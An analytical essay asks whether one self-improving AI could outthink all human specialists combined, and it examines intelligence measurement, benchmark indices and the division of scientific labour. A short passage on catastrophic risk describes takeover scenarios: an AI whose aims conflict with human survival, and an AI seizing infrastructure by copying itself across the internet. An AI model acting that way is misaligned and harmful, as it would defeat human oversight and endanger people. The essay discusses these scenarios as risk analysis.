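# Could one self-improving AI outpace all human specialists combined?

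## The argument and its two claims

Superintelligence is the usual name for a machine intellect that would greatly exceed human performance in nearly every kind of thinking. People who expect one give various reasons, and one of those reasons starts from a fact about people. Human knowledge lies scattered among millions of specialists. A particle physicist seldom knows much cell biology, and neither the physicist nor the biologist could design a chemical plant. An AI could have all of these subjects in one place. If it could also improve itself, it might end up more capable than all the specialists put together. Step by step:

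1. Each human specialist masters only a small part of what humanity knows.
2. A single AI could hold all of it.
3. An AI that improves itself would keep gaining in capability.
4. Therefore a single self-improving AI would outthink all human specialists combined.

Loosely put, such an AI would have "a billion units of smarts". This phrase treats intelligence as one quantity that people can count, add and compare by ratio. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, thinks nobody has justified that assumption, but the premises do not depend on it.

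The conclusion does not follow from premises 1 and 2 alone. They show that the AI would know more than any one specialist, but the specialists together already know everything the AI would know. Tomasik makes this point about an AI that reads the whole internet in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay that dates mostly from 2014. He notes that humanity has already read most of the internet, because humans wrote it. The argument therefore needs the further premise that knowledge is worth more in one mind than in many, because one mind can combine it.

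Premise 3 also has a gap, because a system could improve itself forever without getting far. If the first improvement adds 10 percent of its original ability, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, the system keeps improving but never gets more than 20 percent above where it started.

With both gaps filled, the argument rests on two claims. The breadth claim is that one AI could combine more fields of knowledge than any individual scientist can master. The growth claim is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same, would raise AI capability very fast and very far.

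### Either claim without the other

The breadth claim often appears alone. Downes (2026) summarises Jad Nohra's paper *Measuring Science in Bits, Watts and Lifetimes*, in which Nohra estimates that one person could know all of science until around 1750. On Nohra's account, one AI can already hold the whole of mathematics. The rest of science should fit by around 2030, and the AI will then no longer need science to be divided into disciplines. The breadth claim would still be true if human engineers built this AI and it never improved itself.

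Growth without breadth is just as easy to imagine. A system that does only AI research could quickly design a better successor, and each successor could do the same for a long time. The growth claim would hold for that one skill, but the final version couldn't do a hospital's work because no version had ever learned any biology.

In practice, the two claims probably depend on each other. Tomasik quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who observes that growing knowledge forces people to specialise, so a small group lacks the know-how to get far ahead of everybody else in all areas. An AI project would face the same obstacle unless the AI itself supplied the missing specialists, which is the breadth claim. Conversely, an AI that was very good at AI research might build one that was very good at everything else.

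In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues for roughly this sequence. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects automated research then to produce AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Breadth matters to his case for growth because he thinks AI research rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring subjects, and that AI systems have both.

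Patel also gives a reason to distinguish having knowledge from combining it. Only two years earlier, he had asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why models that knew so much weren't connecting ideas across fields to make discoveries. In mathematics they now do, and hundreds of important results have followed. Storing knowledge, if that is all premise 2 means, was therefore never the hard part, since the models had a great deal of the knowledge well before they could do much with it.

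### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The growth claim is older than the AI systems people now apply it to. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to a 1951 remark by Alan Turing, who thought that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The most quoted version is by the British statistician Irving John Good (1965), who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Today the term means a sharp AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, in which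 years of advances take months or less.

The inference is less secure than "unquestionably" suggests. The definition does imply that the machine could design a better machine. But an explosion follows only if the better machine can do the same, and so on, without the gains shrinking or the delays growing, and Good gave no argument for that. The definition also compares the machine with any single human, however clever, whereas large organisations design computers, drawing on suppliers and a scientific literature. A machine that beat every individual engineer might still design computers more slowly than the industry does.

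Good also considered breadth of knowledge. He estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and noted that machines of the 1960s could already store that many. They lacked recall, the ability to retrieve the right fact at the right moment, in which he thought human memory "reveals its near magic". He also suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at one "megakeynes", a unit of worth rather than intelligence. It was a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes, who by another writer's estimate had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world.

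He forecast that such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. Nobody built one, which counts against his timing but is little evidence about his inference, since the explosion was supposed to start with that machine.

### How a model becomes many workers

Good guessed that the first such machine would use a very large artificial neural network, and present-day AI models are neural networks. A model is in practice a huge file of numbers, which developers set by training. A program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, the model predicts each next fragment, and the program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right fragment more likely next time. After enough repetitions, the file encodes grammar, facts and many problem-solving methods. In a second stage, post-training, developers have the model attempt tasks such as mathematics problems or programming,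 and adjust the numbers to favour the attempts that succeed. Recent improvements come increasingly from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. A model's breadth is largely a by-product of the first stage, because the text covers chemistry, law and everything else people write about.

Copying the file is easy, and each running copy, or instance, has everything the model learned in training. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that developers can also copy the memory state of a running system, so that the duplicate starts with all the experience of the original. A human expert cannot copy experience into an apprentice this way. Instances do not automatically learn from one another, however. What one instance works out stays in its session unless it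 passes the result on or developers train the lesson into the shared file.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing capacity adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, the total would rise by a factor of ten billion. In principle, that is enough to run ten billion instances for every one running today, which is more than the number of people alive. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain, and bigger models would use up part of the gain.

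An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Given a goal, the model writes an instruction, such as a search or a piece of code. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes the next instruction, and the loop continues until the job is finished or abandoned. Developers can also have several agents work together, with one dividing the task and others doing or checking the parts. Genewein and colleagues mention systems of this kind that run tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs.

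### Which AI, and which specialists

"One AI" could mean one running model, many copies of that model working separately, or a team of agents working on a shared task. The idea of a single mind holding all knowledge fits one running model best, but that model would have to be extremely fast to match the output of millions of people. Many separate copies could provide the missing labour, but work that requires a plan and a division of tasks needs a team.

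A team of AI agents has some of the coordination problems that a single mind was supposed to avoid. Agents have to send each other messages, wait for results and catch each other's errors, much as people do. If they are all copies of one broadly trained model, they still have an advantage over a human research group, because the agent that handles the chemistry does not need the biology explained to it. But the copies would also tend to share blind spots, a problem that a group of people with different educations has some protection against.

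"All specialists combined" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the AI is better than each specialist in that specialist's own field, or better than all of them working together. Patel's forecast concerns experts field by field. *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human Scientists* (Landymore, 2026) reports a recent claim by Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI models are now smarter than top scientists, and this too seems to concern experts field by field. Both claims are much weaker than the argument's conclusion on the second reading. Suppose that one instance of the AI did twice the work of the best specialist in every field. A field with ten thousand specialists would still produce far more, until somebody ran several thousand more instances.

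Genewein and colleagues use the demanding reading, or something near it. Their superintelligence must exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, and they count a collective of millions of instances as one system. As a concrete test, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. The AI must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't win by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. The group of experts is only about the size of one research field or a large company, so the test is easier than beating every specialist on Earth at once.

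Some people think the human side of the comparison is already superintelligent. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl applies the word to corporations, democracies and religions, because they have capabilities that no person has alone. Even if we don't call these institutions superintelligent, the AI would be competing with a network of them that has been accumulating methods for centuries.

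### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition, which requires the system's overall performance to vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system, so today's corporations and democracies don't qualify. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes the third form, a quality superintelligence, as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". The usual analogy is with the gap between humans and other animals.

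The forms suit different work. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a little quicker than one. Collectives do well when a job can be split into parts. The guide also notes that nobody quite knows what multiplying quality by ten would mean. Bostrom thought any of the forms could eventually create the others, so their differences would matter most at the beginning.

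Speed is the easiest to quantify. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even if imitating one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, the machine could run 10,000 times faster than a brain. This calculation covers only what hardware permits, not whether anyone can write the software.

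The breadth claim is mainly about quality, since humans cannot combine fields that no person can master together just by working faster. The growth claim could come true in any of the three forms. *Superintelligence 6*, in the same series, describes Bostrom's growth curve, which has separate marks for human-level AI and for a single system as capable as all of human civilisation. The "crossover", after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, lies between the two marks. An AI could pass that point and still be far weaker than the world's specialists combined.

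### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

People can normally restrain a powerful person or company because everyone else together is stronger. An AI that could outthink all specialists combined would remove that safeguard, at least intellectually. If its aims conflicted with human survival, experts could not count on noticing in time or on devising a remedy it had not foreseen. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's intelligence explosion for this reason. Good, however, opened his paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But he also wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make only provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

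The danger could arrive well before the argument's conclusion came true. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* cites the Spanish conquistadors as a case in which fairly small advantages in technology and planning gave one group dominance over another, and suggests that an AI might gain dominance by being strongly superior in only one or two respects. Tomasik doubts that AI would improve itself explosively, but he has a similar worry. He thinks that an AI no smarter than a person might seize the infrastructure that people depend on if it could spread online by copying itself.

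## Whether intelligence can be counted in units

"A billion units of smarts" suggests a simple way to picture the argument. Each specialist has some number of units, and a self-improving AI overtakes all of them combined when its number passes their sum. This only makes sense if intelligence has a unit and a zero that means none at all. Length has both, which is why one plank can be twice as long as another. Temperature in Celsius has a unit, but its zero is the freezing point of water, so a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68° and 50°, so the ratio depends on the scale.

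Brock takes his test for a quantity from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that a quantity needs more than an order from less to more. Its larger amounts must also be made up of smaller ones, as two metres are made up of two single metres. Michell complained that psychologists had built tests that assign numbers to intelligence without first checking whether it has this structure. An IQ score records how far a person is from the average of a reference group, which the testers set at 100. The scale has no zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. Brock compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which others. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

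People in the AI industry sometimes offer formulas for intelligence. Brock quotes Altman's remark that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Taken literally, with base-10 logarithms, this means that a billion times the resources would add nine units. Reaching a billion units would take a quantity of resources with about a billion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. Another formula would give the same machine a very different score.

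Money is another possible unit. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted artificial general intelligence as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Dollars have a zero and a unit, but profits also depend on what customers want. Brock points out that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates.

### Many abilities and no ladder

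In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, goes further than Brock. He thinks intelligence consists of many kinds of cognition, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". If there were a single scale, we could correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla on it, but nobody can. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much worse than we are at most other things.

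Kelly also finds no evidence that intelligence can increase forever. Every other physical quantity seems to have a limit, he says, and he asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answers this well in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited energy supply all restricted the size of the human brain, and natural selection didn't favor skill at algebraic number theory. Intelligence may well have a limit, but it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already reached it.

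Aaronson's opponent, the psychologist Steven Pinker, objects to treating intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency". In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each with the knowledge needed for certain goals in a certain domain. He described the AI systems of the time as idiot savants with little ability to handle problems they weren't set up to solve. That description no longer fits, since a single training process now teaches one model law, chemistry and programming. The gadgets may still be separate inside the model, but developers don't have to build them one at a time.

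In 1904 Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he extracted a common factor from the scores, which psychologists now call *g*. Pinker defends *g* as a measure of differences among people but denies that anyone can extrapolate it to machines. He compares it to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with powerful engines often have good suspension and sound systems too, but the overall rating doesn't help an engineer design a "supervehicle". Computer programs of the 1970s could already beat everyone at some parts of an IQ test, such as recalling strings of digits, but this didn't help cure cancer.

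Aaronson replies that he would recognise a superintelligence if he met one, and that its understanding might exceed the mathematician John von Neumann's by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's. He also imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears of a future device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably have asked why one machine would do such different things, yet computers do them all. This is a fair reply to the claim that superintelligence is incoherent, but it doesn't provide a unit for measuring intelligence.

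The economist Robin Hanson expressed the same doubt in a parody, "The Betterness Explosion", in June 2011. Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, lists it among Hanson's main writings on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims people want them to have. Hanson imagines somebody who discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to become better at everything, including improving the theory. After a few rounds, this person is good enough at business, politics and war to rule the world. Nobody worries about a betterness explosion, because we don't expect one theory to cover better jokes, better sleep and better armies. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is also a label for many different capacities, with no single theory behind them.

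The parody is a little unfair, because mental skills share some mechanisms, while better jokes and better sleep have almost nothing in common that anyone could work on directly. A better memory helps with both law and chemistry, and so does training a neural network on more text. But Hanson could still defend a weaker version of his claim, that if most improvements have to come skill by skill, recursive self-improvement will be slower than it sounds when described as a single number going up.

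### Danger without a scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer no to the question *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* They agree that more hardware won't always produce a smarter AI and that greater intelligence won't always produce greater power. But humans outclass chimpanzees by a wide margin even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and they think a similar gap could open between AI and us.

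This reply refutes Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing. If one system does better than another at every task we care about, we can rank them without a unit, because the better one comes out ahead however we weight the tasks. Kelly expects that no machine will ever do better at every task, since engineers can't optimise everything at once and a general-purpose design loses to specialised ones. Even if he is right, the AI in the argument only has to beat human specialists, not the best specialised machines, and a human specialist is a general-purpose brain that has spent twenty years on one subject.

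The chimpanzee comparison is weaker evidence of how large the gap would be or how soon it would appear. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention that human intelligence, despite its limits, put people on the moon. But hundreds of thousands of people worked on that project, so it demonstrates what many minds can do together as much as one species' advantage in intelligence over another.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

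Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts AI models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index is built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark is only informative for a while, because early models all score near 0% on it and later models all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking benchmarks together. Suppose that models X and Y take an easy test, and Y and Z take a hard one. Y's two scores indicate how much harder the second test is, so X can be compared with Z even though they never took the same test. The paper does this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once.

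Their method gives every model one ability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The predicted score is

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The slope determines how fast the predicted score rises with ability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the examples of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

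The formula uses only the difference between C and D. If we add 1,000 to every ability and every difficulty, each predicted score stays the same, so we could not use test results to decide which version was right. The predictions also stay the same if we multiply all the abilities and difficulties by ten and divide the slopes by ten. The zero and the size of a point are therefore free choices. Ho and colleagues put the zero at the difficulty of one common-sense test, WinoGrande. Epoch AI now assigns 130 to the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

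GPT-5's score is 1.15 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the current scale. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, it was 1.35 or 1.46 times as high, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ratio changes with the choice of zero, so "a billion times smarter" has no meaning on the ECI. Differences between scores do have meaning. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The scale has no maximum.

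A claim about ratios can still make sense if it is about the odds of success instead of ability. These odds, P/(1 − P), equal exp(a(C − D)), so a given gain in points multiplies the odds on a benchmark by the same factor wherever the scale's zero is set. A model would need about 99 more points to have a billion times better odds on ARC-AGI, and about 259 more to have a billion times better odds on WeirdML. There is no reason to treat one of these figures as truer than the other.

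Time is another quantity with a real zero. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of this length. At that rate, a billionfold increase would take about 150 points. A one-hour task would become a billion-hour task, or a year's work for half a million people. No benchmark contains a task anywhere near that long, so the figure is only arithmetic, though it does refer to a measurable quantity.

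### Current scores

The highest score so far is 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9, 2026. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly ties with Fable 5.2. In an October issue of the same newsletter, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both at 166. The last two columns below are the formula's predictions from these scores, not test results.

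| Model | ECI | Predicted WeirdML score | Predicted ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 84% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 91% | over 99% |

The jump from 169 to 174 would barely show on ARC-AGI, so Epoch AI needs harder benchmarks to detect it. Each score also has a margin of error. Epoch AI recently switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible abilities for each model and the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

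"More capable" here means better on average over the benchmarks, and the average can hide a reversal. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra an initial overall score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower overall score, 164, but got 167 for software. (Both overall scores later rose a little. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results come in.)

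Ho and colleagues admit that one number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, but their formula explained, on average, 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. This is somewhat encouraging for those who believe in a general factor of machine intelligence. However, Pinker's remark about cars applies here too, because a company that can afford to make its model better at mathematics can usually afford to make it better at programming.

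### A measure with a zero and a ceiling

It is possible to define intelligence so that it has a zero. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter first collected 70-odd expert definitions, as Brock mentions, and then proposed their own in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent π that acts in every environment a computer could simulate and receives rewards. Its score is

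Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so every extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

A score of zero would mean no reward anywhere, and an agent that scores 0.4 can expect twice as much weighted reward as one that scores 0.2, so "twice as intelligent" has a definite meaning. But the weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. If humans scored 0.01, nothing could be more than a hundred times as intelligent as a human. An AI could be a billion times as intelligent only if humans scored less than a billionth, which would be surprisingly low on a test that gives so much weight to simple environments.

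Nobody can calculate these scores, because no program can work out K for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K, and Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make a dull agent score close to the maximum. And the measure excludes thinking time. An agent that needs a century to choose each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly, although only the faster agent could compete with the world's specialists.

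### Adding minds together

Even with a perfect measure of one mind, we wouldn't know how to add up many. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the members' contributions combine. In an additive task, such as shovelling snow, the group's output is the sum of what its members do. A disjunctive task needs only one member to succeed, as with a riddle whose answer everybody recognises once they hear it. In a conjunctive task, such as climbing on one rope, the group does only as well as its weakest member.

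A hundred equally able people can shovel a hundred times as much snow as one person if they keep out of each other's way. If each has an independent 1% chance of solving a riddle, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the group has a 63% chance of solving it. A second hundred people would raise this only to 87%. If a job has a hundred parts, and each person has a 99% chance of getting their own part right, the whole job has only a 37% chance of success. Adding more parts, with a person for each, would lower that chance further.

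The breadth claim is about problems that require knowledge of several fields. Suppose a solution will occur only to somebody who knows five particular fields, and everyone in the group knows only one. Then each person's chance of finding it is zero, and a million people have no better chance than a hundred. Allowing for a few polymaths changes little. If each of ten million specialists had an independent 1% chance of knowing any given field, the expected number who knew all five would be 0.001. An AI that knew all five could solve the problem first without being cleverer than any of the specialists. Human teams avoid some of this difficulty by explaining their fields to each other, and it isn't clear how many important problems require one mind to know all the relevant fields.

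A hundred people may be worth a hundred individuals, 63 or none, depending on the task. "All specialists combined" is therefore not a particular amount of intelligence that an AI could exceed.

The same difficulty arises with copies of an AI. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt on half of all riddles and no chance on the other half. Its average is 1%, like the people's. But a hundred copies will solve only 43% of the riddles, and no number of copies will solve more than half, because they all fail on the same ones.

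### The argument without units

We can restate the argument in terms of which tasks a system can do, how fast and at what cost:

1. Some valuable tasks require knowledge of several fields at once, and a single AI can do them sooner or more cheaply than any team of specialists.
2. AI systems can do the work of AI research, and each generation helps to produce a successor that can do more tasks, or do the same tasks faster or for less money.
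3. If this continues long enough, an AI system will do virtually any intellectual task sooner and more cheaply than all human specialists working together.

Genewein and colleagues' test already has roughly this form, since it pits an AI against tens of thousands of experts who have ten years to work on one problem. The restatement also avoids some arguments about what thinking is. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a guest in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, but an engineer can check whether a chip design works without knowing whether the designer reasons as people do.

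The choice of tasks greatly affects how capable a model appears. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models work that staff at their institute, Epoch AI, regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models earned an average of 65% of the available marks. They suggest that benchmarks overstate AI's usefulness partly because developers sometimes train for them and partly because benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Hong (2026) tested newer models in a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and found that even the two with the highest ECI scores fell short of the standard for an employee.

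Those two models have roughly the same ECI score, but they aren't interchangeable. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, even though Astra was bad at software engineering, and described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. In separate tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). That is cheap for a task that would take a lawyer a day, but far too much for one a clerk can do in five minutes. The clerk may not stay cheaper for long, though, because the price of any given level of AI performance has been falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

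## Why human knowledge is split among specialists

A surgeon who does one operation every day gets better at it than a surgeon who does fifty different ones, so some specialisation would make sense even if people lived for ever. The breadth claim also assumes that scientists are narrow partly because they have no time to be broad, and that science loses something as a result. There is good evidence that time is a constraint, but the evidence of a loss is weaker, and the best-known example is less convincing than it first sounds.

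### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, starts from the fact that people are born knowing very little and learn at a limited speed. He argues that as knowledge accumulates, inventors have more to learn before they can add to it. They can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by mastering a smaller area, which makes them depend on colleagues. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who was probably the only person in the world who did.

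Jones looked for this pattern in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The patent records don't include dates of birth, so he ran inventors' names and postcodes through a public website of birthdays and found a unique match for 56,281 of them. (They are not a random sample of inventors, as he admits.)

| Measure | Change over time | Difference between fields |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade | Almost none, with an average of about 29 in 31 of 36 fields |
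| Inventors per patent | From 1.73 to 2.33 | From 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs |
| Chance that a lone inventor switches field for the next patent | Down about 6% per decade | Lower where a patent builds on more earlier patents |

To measure the trend in age at first patent, Jones counted only people who got their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35. This limits how much the average age could change, though he got similar results with other age ranges.

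Inventors' age hardly differs between fields, although we might expect people who invent drugs to study for longer than people who invent toys. Jones explains this with a model in which people choose their field partly for the income. If one field required much more study for the same reward, people would avoid it until the lack of competition made it pay better. In the end, inventors in every field do about the same amount of study, and the deeper fields are divided among more people.

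In the model, the knowledge behind each type of product lies around a circle, and an inventor learns some stretch of it. If b is the breadth of her stretch and D is the depth of knowledge in the field, she learns an amount b × D, and her education costs

E = (b × D)^ε,

where ε is a positive number. A larger b gives her more ideas, but D grows as technology advances. Suppose that a field becomes twice as deep and new inventors study 50% more than their predecessors did. Each of them then covers only three quarters as much of the field.

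Every new human inventor has to go through the education E again. The developers of an AI model pay to train it once and can then copy it as often as they like, so they have much less reason to choose a small breadth of knowledge b.

Jones's more controversial claim is that the burden of knowledge also explains why economic growth hasn't sped up even though far more people now do research. *against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests that ideas may face more obstacles on the way to becoming products, or that scientific institutions may waste the extra money they receive. Neither suggestion explains well why teams are larger in fields with more prior knowledge. The breadth claim only requires people's expertise to be narrower than some of the problems they work on, whether or not the burden of knowledge is the main cause of slow growth.

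### Larger teams and unusual combinations

Research papers show the same trend as patents. In a database of 19.9 million papers, the average number of authors per paper in science and engineering rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. The share of papers with more than one author rose from 17.5% in 1955 to 51.5% in 2000 in the social sciences, and from 19% to 57% in mathematics. Most mathematicians don't need a laboratory, so expensive equipment can't be the whole reason for the rise. Cheaper communication probably helped, but the burden of knowledge could also be a cause.

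Teams have also overtaken lone scientists in producing the most influential work. In the 1950s, a lone scientist was more likely than a team to write one of the most cited papers. By 2000, a team's paper in science or engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a lone author's to receive at least 1,000 citations. Teams can cite their own work more often than one person can, but the pattern remains when self-citations are excluded.

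Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, tried to measure how scientists combine earlier work. For each of 17.9 million papers, they recorded which journals appeared together in its reference list. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of citations the same, to see how often each pair of journals would appear together by chance. They counted a pair as novel if it appeared less often than expected by chance.

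By this standard, most science is very conventional. Novel pairs made up at least a tenth of the combinations in only about 41% of papers. The table gives the percentage of papers from the 1990s that became "hits", meaning they were in the top 5% for citations after eight years.

| | Novel pairs make up at least a tenth | Fewer novel pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pair more conventional than in most papers | 9.11% | 5.82% |
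| Typical pair less conventional than in most papers | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Papers with many novel pairs and a less conventional core did only slightly better than the 5% average. The most successful papers stayed mostly within a familiar literature and added something from outside it. Teams of three or more brought in outside material more often, with enough novel pairs in 49.7% of their papers, compared with 36.1% of papers by lone authors.

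Citations measure attention as well as quality, and able scientists may be better both at choosing which ideas to import from other fields and at the rest of their work, so the figures don't prove that importing an idea improves a paper. If it does, an AI would probably have to know one field as well as its specialists do before its knowledge of other fields helped much.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

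In 1986 Don Swanson found a medical idea that two groups of researchers had each published half of. He was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician (*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*). He was interested in Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close.

*EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes Swanson's steps. His search for Raynaud's turned up a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched for articles on these properties without Raynaud's in the title, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. He also noticed a link through platelets, the cell fragments that form clots. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, platelets tend to clump together in Raynaud's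 patients, and an ingredient of fish oil reduces the clumping.

In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles about fish oil with 34 about the blood changes that might help Raynaud's patients. No citations connected the two groups. Anyone who read both groups could have inferred that fish oil might help these patients, but apparently nobody had published the idea. Swanson called such hidden conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge".

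A clinical trial soon gave him some support. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or olive oil and tested their fingers in cold water. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before an attack had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which results from another disease, did not benefit.

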